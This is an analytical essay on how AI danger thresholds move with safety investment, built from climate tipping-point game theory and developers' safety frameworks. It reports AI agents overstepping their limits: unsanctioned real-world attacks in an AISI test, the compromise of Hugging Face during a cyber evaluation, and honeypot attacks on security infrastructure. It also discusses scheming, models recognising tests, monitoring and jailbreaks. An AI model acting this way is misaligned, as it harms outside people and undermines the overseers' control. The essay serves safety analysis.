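# AI Danger Thresholds That Move with Safety Investment

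## How climate games treat a tipping point as fixed

An AI danger threshold is the level of capability at which the risk of catastrophe from an AI system reaches a stated limit, given the safeguards in place. Capability means what a system can do, such as write working software or find security flaws in a computer network. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the aims its developers intend, and a well-aligned system is less dangerous than a badly aligned one of the same capability. Developers can therefore change their distance from the threshold by building a more capable system or by changing how much capability is safe.

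Economists' theory of groups that approach a catastrophic threshold together comes from work on climate change. A climate tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet, shifts into a new state and does not easily return. In the standard games, countries choose how far to cut emissions, which affects how near they come to the tipping point but not where it lies. Economists call such a threshold exogenous because it is set outside the game, in this case by physics. The AI threshold is at least partly endogenous, meaning that it depends on what the players do, because their safety investment can move it.

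The players in the AI case are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California defined the term in SB 53, a transparency law of September 2025. The law applies to entities that "trained or initiated the training" of high-compute models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the cut-off as more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used in training.

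People who watch AI companies already describe safety as something that can fall behind. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called the gap between technical progress and effective safeguards a critical challenge in a statement carried by AAP (*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) records that Singapore held an international meeting in May 2026 to encourage enough investment in safety research to keep up with capabilities. An ice sheet's tipping point does not depend on research investment in this way.

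### The threshold game

Avoiding a climate catastrophe is a public good because everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing towards it. Players are therefore tempted to free ride, or let the others pay. Whether they do depends on the game's Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. If the best outcome for the group is not an equilibrium, at least one player always has a reason to abandon it, so an agreement to reach it needs some means of enforcement.

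Most of the older literature on climate treaties assumed that damage rises smoothly with emissions, and its outlook for cooperation was gloomy. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the Columbia University economist Scott Barrett (2013) instead modeled damage that jumps at a threshold, and found that the outlook changed completely if countries knew where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested a simpler version of the model in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

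Their game has N identical countries and two ways to cut emissions. Technology A is ordinary abatement, which costs cA per unit, but each country has only qA units available. Technology B represents removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and costs more, at cB per unit. Each unit of either technology slows gradual climate change, a benefit worth b to every country. Most of the total benefit is an externality, an effect of one player's action on others. With ten countries, nine tenths of it goes to the other nine.

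Barrett and Dannenberg assumed that cB > bN > cA > b. A cheap unit costs a country more than that country gets back (cA > b), but less than the whole group gets back (bN > cA). An expensive unit costs more than the whole group gets back (cB > bN). If gradual change were the only problem, the group would want every cheap unit and no expensive ones, but a self-interested country would buy neither. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had contributed.

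With a tipping point added, every country loses X if total abatement Q falls short of the threshold. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax, and nobody knows exactly where. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is zero if Q is below that range, (Q − Qmin)/(Qmax − Qmin) if Q is inside it, and one if Q is above it. Cheap units alone cannot bring Q into the range, so avoiding catastrophe also requires some of the expensive ones.

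Should the group pay for complete safety, which means abating all the way to Qmax? It wants the cheap units anyway, so the extra bill is for Qmax − N·qA expensive ones. Each costs cB and returns bN to the group by slowing gradual change, a net cost of cB − bN. In exchange the group escapes a total loss of XN. Complete safety is collectively best when

XN ≥ (cB − bN)(Qmax − N·qA).

A single country does a different sum. Suppose that the others do their share and that the total stands somewhere inside the range. One more expensive unit costs this country cB. It returns b, and it raises the probability of escape by 1/(Qmax − Qmin), which is worth X/(Qmax − Qmin) to the country that buys it. The purchase pays when

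b + X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB,

and rearranging gives

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X/(cB − b).

Barrett and Dannenberg call the right-hand side the dividing line. When the range of possible thresholds is narrower than this, complete safety is a Nash equilibrium. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no country can reach the range alone. The countries therefore face a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and need only settle on the one they all prefer. When the range is wider than the dividing line, the safe equilibrium disappears. The only equilibrium left is for no country to abate, which puts the countries back in a prisoners' dilemma, but one that now ends in catastrophe.

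The dividing line depends on a single country's loss, cost and benefit, not on the number of countries, N. Only the width of the threshold's range matters, so a threshold between 145 and 155 has the same effect as one between 345 and 355, provided that complete safety is still worth the group's money. Whether it is worth the money does depend on N, because the group counts every country's loss. There is therefore a wide region where safety is clearly worth buying for the group, but no country has a private reason to buy the last units.

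### The experiment

In the laboratory, players in groups of ten contributed poker chips, which represented abatement. Each player had €11, enough to buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15, which everyone could cover from a separate €20 fund. With X = 15, cB = 1 and b = 0.05, the dividing line is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The condition for complete safety to be collectively best holds for any Qmax up to 400 chips, far above any value in the experiment.

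Barrett and Dannenberg had data on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in five treatments, with ten groups of ten in each. The results for the widest range and for the known threshold came from their 2012 experiment. Students first played five practice rounds in changing groups, then one round for money. The instructions did not mention climate change. Each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither binding, then saw the others' proposals and pledges before deciding what to give. A computerised spinning wheel then set the threshold. The treatments differed only in the range around the threshold's mean, which was always 150 chips.

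| Threshold (chips) | Width | Own return on one more expensive chip | Mean group contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 for the 150th chip | 150.9 | 8 of 10 groups safe |
| 145/155 | 10 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 groups certain of safety, 6 with a 30–80% chance |
| 140/160 | 20 | €0.80 | 117.4 | No group safe |
| 135/165 | 30 | €0.55 | 112.9 | No group safe |
| 100/200 | 100 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 9 groups with no chance, 1 with a 7% chance |

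Cooperation breaks down where the theory predicts. Widening the range from 10 to 20 chips adds little uncertainty in everyday terms, yet average contributions dropped by 36 chips, and the most generous of the ten groups in 140/160 stopped at 139, one chip below the bottom of the range. The payoffs in that treatment show why. If everyone gives 16 chips, catastrophe is impossible and each player ends with €12.00. A player who gives only the ten cheap chips and withholds the six expensive ones saves €6, leaves the group at 154 with a 70% chance of escape, and expects €13.20. If all ten do this, the total is 100 chips, the loss is certain, and each player has only the reserve fund left.

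Players also kept their pledges less often as the range widened. Average pledges were similar across treatments, at about 15 chips each when players knew the threshold and nearly 16 in 100/200. But the share of players who gave at least what they had pledged fell from 98% in the 150 treatment to 80% in 145/155, and then to 55%, 46% and 18% as the range widened further. When asked afterwards whether they had trusted the others to keep their pledges, 47% answered "very much" in 145/155 and 27% in 140/160.

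The theory correctly predicted the fate of the groups but not the size of their contributions. Players on the wrong side of the dividing line should have given nothing, but they gave between 77 and 117 chips per group. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that groups in prisoners' dilemma experiments usually contribute something, and that the chips here cost next to nothing. The difference between eight safe groups in 150 and four fully safe groups in 145/155 was not statistically significant, but with only ten groups per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence for a difference across the dividing line is much stronger, with p-values below 0.01.

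If uncertainty about the threshold follows a uniform distribution, there is a level of abatement at which the risk drops to exactly zero, and players can coordinate on that level. Barrett regarded this case as unusually favourable, and even there he expected chances to coordinate to be very limited. He found in his earlier model that uncertainty about the threshold normally makes coordination collapse, with thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions giving much the same result. A precise dividing line is therefore partly a product of the uniform distribution, but the broader finding that an uncertain threshold deters poorly doesn't depend on it.

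Repetition also softens the effect. In the game above, everyone decides once, and then the wheel spins. (Models that run through time usually describe danger by a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.) In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds, so each could see what the others paid. When the threshold was known to be $120, groups avoided catastrophe with an average probability of 90%. When it could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, the average was 42%, which is low but well above the near-zero rate in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest treatment.

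Some of the groups that faced this uncertainty also received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–132 raised the probability to 61%, though with ten groups per treatment the improvement was not statistically significant. A warning that narrowed it to only $84–156 had no visible benefit, with a probability of 38%. Even after the more precise warning, only a fifth of groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety. Hurlstone and colleagues read this as support for the 2014 result, and they seem right on the main point, that information has to be very precise before it changes behaviour.

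### Why a known threshold needs no enforcer

With an ordinary public good, a free rider takes a little from everyone and suffers only a small part of the damage. With a known threshold, a player whose shirking leaves the group short suffers the full loss. Suppose that nine players in the 150 treatment each give their 15 chips. If the tenth also gives 15, at a cost of €6, that player ends with €12.50. If the tenth gives nothing, the group stops at 135 chips, which triggers the €15 loss and leaves that player with €2.75. In Barrett's phrase, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because the loss follows immediately and in full, without any court or treaty body having to notice the shirking.

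This deterrent works only because each player's contribution decides whether disaster occurs. When the threshold is uncertain, a missing chip only raises the chance of disaster, by 5 percentage points in the 140/160 treatment, and the player who withholds it bears just €0.75 of the group's €7.50 expected loss. Barrett explains this through the damage function. Damages jump at a known threshold, but averaging over many possible thresholds makes expected damages rise gradually, which restores the usual incentive to free ride.

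Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does no such harm. If X is equally likely to be €10 or €20, a player who cares about expected money treats it as €15, and the threshold stays where it was. Barrett assumed players of this kind, so the claim is weaker for people who are strongly averse to risk, but it explains why this literature focuses so much on where the threshold lies. The formula also suggests remedies other than better science. If the expensive chips had cost €0.60, the dividing line would have been 27.3 chips, and the unlucky groups in 140/160 would have been playing a coordination game.

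Even when players know the threshold, they need some way to avoid the bad equilibrium in which nobody contributes, and communication seems to be the main way. Barrett revisits an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, the model for the repeated game described above. Six players had €40 each and needed to raise €120 together or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. They knew the threshold but could not talk, and only five of ten groups succeeded. Barrett worked out how a treaty would change the same game. If all six players sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one withdraws, the other five do best to cut their joint payment to €84, which is just enough to make it worthwhile for the outsider to pay the missing €36. The outsider then keeps only €4, so no player wants to leave the treaty.

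Where the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg want countries to punish those that don't cooperate. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty that restricts trade with countries outside it. They also cite a well-known estimate that put the danger point for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Given that range, and if avoiding catastrophe is worth the collective cost, countries would do best together to stay at 350. But unless the range is also narrow enough to fall below the dividing line, they could be expected to exceed 550.

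### Can a climate threshold move?

The games described so far treat the threshold as fixed. Players may not know where it is, and Hurlstone and colleagues let them learn more about it halfway through, but no player can change it. This is reasonable for the measures in the game. Carbon removal, the expensive technology B, takes greenhouse gas out of the air, which moves the climate further from the tipping point but doesn't change the temperature at which the ice sheet tips.

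The Amazon forest is a harder case. *Deforestation-induced drying lowers Amazon climate threshold* (Wunderling, Sakschewski and colleagues, 2026) models the river basin as a grid of cells about one degree across, each of which can be forest or can tip into a treeless state if it gets too dry. The cells depend on one another because the forest makes part of its own rain, up to half of it in some places. Trees draw water from the soil and release it through their leaves, and the wind carries the moisture further inland, where it falls again. Cutting down trees in the east of the basin therefore reduces rainfall in the cells downwind. If those cells then tip, the cells further downwind receive even less rain.

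Without deforestation, Wunderling and colleagues found a critical range at 3.7–4.0 °C of global warming, beyond which up to a third of the forest risks losing its stability. With 22–28% of the basin deforested, the critical range fell to 1.5–1.9 °C, and 62–77% of the forest was at risk. Clearing about 15%, roughly today's level, produced no large-scale transition in the model. The two ranges aren't exactly comparable, since the area that tips is about twice as large in the deforested case, but a drop of around two degrees is too large to dismiss on that ground. In the game's terms, clearing the forest increases the number of chips that everybody has to contribute.

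The direction of the effect is more credible than the exact numbers, because it is well established that less forest means less rain. All of the rainfall and drought data come from a single Earth system model, which does not simulate fire explicitly. The deforestation scenario is also severe, with clearing along planned infrastructure projects and almost no effort to stop it. The temperatures mark the point at which the change becomes inevitable if conditions persist, though the change itself might take decades or centuries. However, when Wunderling and colleagues varied several modelling assumptions, including how well trees adapt to drought, the threshold without deforestation stayed above about 3.5 °C.

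The threshold can also rise again. Wunderling and colleagues argue that replanting may restore moisture recycling more quickly than it restores lost species, and mention a Brazilian plan to restore around 12 million hectares. Nobre, a researcher who was not involved in the study, told Mongabay in *Deforestation and warming could push Amazon to tipping point by 2040s* (2026) that countries need to end deforestation, replant on a large scale and keep warming below 1.8 °C. Limiting warming keeps temperatures further from the threshold, while the forest measures affect where the threshold lies.

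Physics fixes the Amazon's tipping boundary as a line on a graph of warming against forest cover. The warming threshold shifts only because people change the forest cover, so one could object that the boundary itself hasn't moved. That is correct, but the same is true of AI if we graph capability against safeguards. A threshold is endogenous if the players' choices determine which part of the line they will meet. By that definition the Amazon's threshold is endogenous too, and climate and AI differ in degree.

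The climate and AI cases still differ greatly. Far more people emit carbon than clear rainforest, so most players in the climate game have little direct control over the Amazon's threshold. Players can mostly just repair damage to the forest, because in the model an intact forest still tips at about 4 °C, and replanting cannot be expected to raise the threshold beyond that. AI safeguards have no obvious equivalent ceiling and can in principle keep improving. The companies that make AI systems more capable also employ many of the researchers who work on making them safe, so one firm's decision about where to put its staff and computers can change both the distance to the threshold and the threshold itself.

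## How alignment, security and deployment choices move the danger threshold

A little notation makes the definition of the danger threshold exact. Let R(C, S) be the probability of catastrophe over some period, such as a year, when the most capable system has capability C and safeguards S are in place. The risk rises with C and falls as S improves. Let ρ be the tolerance, the highest risk that whoever is deciding will accept. The danger threshold C* is the capability at which the risk reaches that tolerance:

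R(C*, S) = ρ.

This threshold moves if the safeguards or the tolerance change, or if people revise their estimate of R. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk in percent equals C/S, S is 50 and the tolerance is 1%. The threshold is then 50, and each of the following changes raises it to 60.

| Change | New threshold | Actual annual risk at capability 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards improve from 50 to 60 | 60 | Falls from 1% to 0.83% |
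| Tolerance rises from 1% to 1.2% | 60 | Stays at 1% |
| Researchers learn that the risk is really C/(1.2S) | 60 | Was 0.83% all along |

Better safeguards or a better estimate of the threshold might each make a developer feel free to build a system of capability 60, but only the safeguards make the system at 50 safer. A better estimate changes only where people believe the threshold is. The new estimate may well be lower, though, and it can prevent a disaster if it leads a developer to stop in time.

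Outsiders often can't tell these changes apart, because they see only a company's decision that it may release a more capable system. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety rules is a fairly clear case of changed tolerance. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's model safer. The second release may add little risk once the first is out, but the total risk is still higher than if both companies had held back.

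A threshold can also move independently of the players' choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a "safety threshold" rises at a constant speed. The gap D is the capability frontier (the capability of the more advanced firm) minus this threshold. The hazard rate is zero when D ≤ 0 and λ0 + φ(D) when D > 0, where λ0 allows for a sudden jump in risk at the threshold and φ(D) can grow with the gap. This threshold is thus the special case with a tolerance of zero. It represents things like the state of alignment research, but it is exogenous because neither firm can change its speed.

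### Carlsmith's safety range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets out a model in which people can move the threshold. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has developed or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it can develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Given a probability of failure that counts as safe, the top of the range is that developer's danger threshold.

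Carlsmith names three factors that decide whether a developer succeeds. Safety progress extends the range and makes it easier to develop a given level of capability safely. Risk evaluation means tracking the frontier and the range, and forecasting where the next step will put them. Capability restraint is the ability to stop or change course when the next step would be unsafe. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some of the walls carry a slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight (risk evaluation) and the option of standing still (restraint).

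In the notation above, safety progress improves S, risk evaluation improves the estimate of R, and restraint keeps C below C*. Carlsmith's factors do not include tolerance because he takes the safety standard as given. That is reasonable for an essay about how to become safer, but it leaves out that a company can bring its frontier back inside its safety range on paper by tolerating more risk.

Carlsmith also separates what people control from what they don't. The problem profile is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is. It includes which training methods tend to produce scheming, where a model hides its aims from its developers in order to pursue them later, and how much performance a developer loses by keeping a model's reasoning readable. Nature sets these facts, much as physics sets the Amazon's tipping boundary, and people are uncertain about them. The competence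 profile is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid disaster, and this is largely up to people. The overall probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure | profile),

summed over all the problem profiles that might turn out to be the real one. Better safety work lowers the second term. A discovery that alignment is easier than people feared changes only the first, which is the case in the last row of the table.

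Carlsmith does not think people should aim for safety under every possible problem profile. A developer who insists on provably safe systems may neglect less ambitious measures that would work in most cases. But he thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to plans that would succeed only if it is easy.

He acknowledges that the model simplifies several things. Real capability has many dimensions, so there are unsafe regions rather than a single point at which danger starts. Safety comes in degrees, and failures differ in severity. The model also treats development and deployment as one step. It leaves out interactions between the risks that different developers create, and the possibility that a developer knows a safe method but uses an unsafe one.

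Of these, the single dimension probably matters most for using the model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, at the top risk level for cybersecurity, one level lower for biology and chemistry, and lower again for the ability to improve AI systems. Each kind of danger has its own threshold, and a filter that blocks requests for hacking help doesn't raise the threshold for biological weapons. The number of developers also matters, because each has its own frontier and safety range, and one company's precautions cannot protect the world from systems built by a careless developer.

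### Five ways to raise the threshold

**Alignment training** makes a system less likely to do harm that nobody asked for. It changes the model itself, so its effect should last when someone switches off the filters around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of this with "honeypots", tempting targets planted to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. When run without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

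These are a company's tests of its own product, and alignment training usually fails by producing a model that behaves well in the situations its developers thought to test and badly elsewhere. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than Sol was. Astra seems to need monitoring less often, but monitoring it may reveal less. If so, one component of S improved while another got worse, and we cannot tell from the honeypot result alone how far the threshold moved.

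**Security of model weights** guards against theft. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies and tightened the rules on who could access them. A single theft makes every restriction on access useless for the stolen copy, which the developer cannot recall, whereas a filter that misses one request in a hundred still stops the rest. Weight security does not prevent harm from the copies that the developer runs itself.

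**Containment during training and testing** limits the damage a system can do before release. Developers run the system in a sealed computing environment (a sandbox), restrict its network connections and monitor what it does. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. No criminal had instructed them to attack. In response to the incident, OpenAI strengthened its isolation, network controls and monitoring, and paused some of its training for two weeks.

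Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the same model could be on the safe side of the threshold as a public product and on the dangerous side in the company's own laboratory. The claim is plausible, but it is counterfactual and comes from the company whose containment failed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar failure in the same month. AISI ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times across seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the programs that detect and block misuse, and had given the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of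 them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI reported no matching runs with the classifiers on, so this result does not measure how much depends on safeguards. The 19 actions also came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so they are not 19 independent observations. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although in other runs agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI says it gave no specific instruction against using the internet in this way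 because it did not think models with alignment training would need one.

AISI explained that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Its safeguards stayed the same while the models became too capable for them to be adequate. AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the test, and discovered the activity only when its general security system flagged unusual data transfers.

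**Restrictions on access and use** target people who would misuse a model. A developer can screen conversations, close accounts, reserve some functions for customers it has checked, or train the model to refuse harmful requests. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round the refusals. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at a model that refuses 91.5% of the time, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the refusals.

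Restrictions can also fail by blocking legitimate work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI warned the safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate activity, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a flagged task run through OpenAI's API stops. A developer that loses customers this way has a reason to loosen the restrictions.

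**Society's own defences** are the only safeguard on this list that limits the harm a given capability can do, whoever built or uses the system. Carlsmith calls strengthening them "hardening the world". During its evaluation, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix such a flaw and users install the update, no attacker can exploit it, even with a stolen model or one from a less careful company.

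This route's weakness is that it depends on thousands of organisations that did not choose to be part of a safety plan. Some update their software slowly or never, and a model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them. AISI said that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive agent or a busier maintainer might have changed the result.

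### How the threshold can fall

All of these gains can be reversed. Theft of a model can undo its developer's restrictions overnight. A new jailbreak lowers the threshold for everyone who knows it until the developer finds a fix. A badly configured test also lowers the threshold for as long as the test lasts.

Less obviously, new tools might make a model more dangerous a year after its release, even if the model itself hasn't changed. OpenAI treats its capability tests as a lower bound because better prompting, further training, more running time or different supporting software could bring out abilities that the tests missed. Whether this counts as a falling threshold or a rising frontier depends partly on the definition of capability, but the gap between them grows by the same amount either way. If C is the score that the developer measured before release, the threshold has fallen. Carlsmith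 counts the powers and tools that people give a system as part of its capability, so by his definition the frontier has risen.

A fall in the threshold is especially awkward because it can leave systems already in use above it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the gap and not on whether anyone is still developing, so firms that pause remain exposed until safety catches up. Unlike those firms, a real developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though it can't withdraw a stolen one. The possibility of a fall is a good reason to stay some distance below the estimated threshold, since a developer that plans to sit exactly on it is assuming that none of its safeguards will ever get worse.

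### Capability levels in developers' rules

The "thresholds" in AI companies' safety rules differ from the danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical capability levels, each of which triggers safeguard requirements. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also meet that standard during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI then judges how likely severe harm is, taking the safeguards into account. In effect, when C reaches a fixed level, the company must improve S to keep C* above C.

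For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The announcement reflected a revised estimate of R, not a change in the model's danger. Because of the revision, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved S.

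On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Part of the evidence was a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from more recent flaws, and Astra far outperformed Sol on that one too. Results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, were slightly more reassuring. Irregular gave both models 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating may therefore be somewhat cautious, depending on how well protected a system must be to count as hardened.

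OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, made a recommendation based on a confidential report on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The company's position is therefore that Astra is above the Critical capability level but, as released, below the danger threshold, which is true only if the safeguards work.

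Outsiders can't really check whether the position is correct, because OpenAI does not state its risk tolerance, ρ in the equation at the start of this section. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rules, objects that the instruction to "sufficiently minimize" risk would fit any level of dangerous capability. Without ρ, nobody can calculate C* or distinguish a real improvement in safeguards from a more relaxed attitude to risk. OpenAI could fairly answer that nobody knows how to reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack. But its published comparisons are mostly between Astra and Sol, and a model can be better protected than its predecessor yet more dangerous if its capability has grown faster than its protection.

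Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards to capability under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because it judged Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for general use, are the two configurations of a single model. Releasing the model in two forms makes sense only if the danger depends on more than the underlying model. Likewise, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from deploying Opus 4.8 as low "given our current mitigations".

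The capability levels can move too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* compares the old and new wording of CB-2, one of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The old wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, the test is whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test, read literally, seems harder to meet. A model that would have received the CB-2 label under the old wording might therefore not receive it under the new one, even though it would be just as dangerous.

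Deciding whether a model has reached a capability level also takes judgement. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the company's promise to write such reports for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it need not rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This seems sensible, because if a company cannot say with confidence whether a model has reached a level, it is safer to do the work that level would require.

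### How far can the threshold move?

As safeguards improve, C* might keep rising indefinitely, or it might level off at some capability beyond which no available safeguard keeps the risk within tolerance. Researchers who know the same evidence disagree about which of these is right. Their disagreement is about the shape of R, which is part of Carlsmith's problem profile.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* discusses some of the optimists. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that models learn a lot about human values from their training text, so developers have less to instil afterwards. He also argues that developers can learn from repeated failures, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency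 cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Because the new estimate excludes future progress, the drop mainly reflects a change in how hard he thinks the problem is, which is welcome but doesn't itself make any system safer.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve safeguards gradually as models improve, but he says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Much of today's safety work depends on people telling good behaviour from bad, which gets harder when the system knows more than they do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely as systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide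 what they do. If he is right, R rises steeply just beyond the region where developers have data. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that researchers who study weaker systems often can't tell whether their results will hold for stronger ones.

One proposed solution is to have weaker but trusted models monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, says the basic versions of this have worked better than he expected, though he thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He still considers the risk "very elastic" to effort, and has written that political will for international coordination and serious investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If risk responds this strongly to effort, people can move the danger threshold a long way, though 7%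 would still be far above what most people would accept from any other technology.

How far the threshold needs to move depends on how much risk people accept. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the standards people apply to nuclear reactors. By that standard, frontier systems are already well past the threshold. People with the same view of the technology can therefore disagree about whether AI has crossed it if they accept different levels of risk.

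The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising. He quotes Anthropic's assessment that the alignment risk from Opus 4.8 is very low, but higher than for the company's models before Mythos Preview. An optimist could accept this and reply that the remedy is more safety work, perhaps done by AI systems themselves.

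The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on alignment, don't think more of the current kind of work would be enough. In a 2024 strategy update that Carlsmith quotes, MIRI reported that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather enhance human intelligence first and let smarter people work on the problem. As Carlsmith understands the plan, it begins with a global pause, since enhancement could take a long time. MIRI therefore expects the threshold to level off below superintelligence as long as ordinary humans do the research, but not necessarily forever.

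Carlsmith doubts that enhanced humans would be as safe as the plan requires. He suggests that people can live with one another's motives largely because no individual has much chance of taking over the world, but someone with greatly enhanced abilities might have that chance.

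## When safety work and capability work help or hinder each other

Economists call two activities complements when more of one raises the return to the other, and substitutes when it lowers that return. People often call safety and capability complements without saying in what respect, but the answer can differ between payoffs, research and budgets. Safety can raise the payoff from capability because a safer system is easier to sell and use. Capable models can speed up safety research, and some safety techniques make models more useful. But the two compete for budget, because developers could use the compute, staff and time needed to raise the danger threshold to build a more capable system instead.

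### What safety adds to the value of capability

Suppose that a system of capability C with safeguards S earns its developer B(C) if nothing goes wrong. Let p(C, S) be the probability that a serious failure, such as a disaster or a forced recall, wipes out those earnings. The system's expected value is

V = B(C)(1 − p(C, S)).

The cross-partial derivative of V measures how much a little more safety changes the value of a little more capability:

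∂²V/∂C∂S = −B′(C)·∂p/∂S − B(C)·∂²p/∂C∂S.

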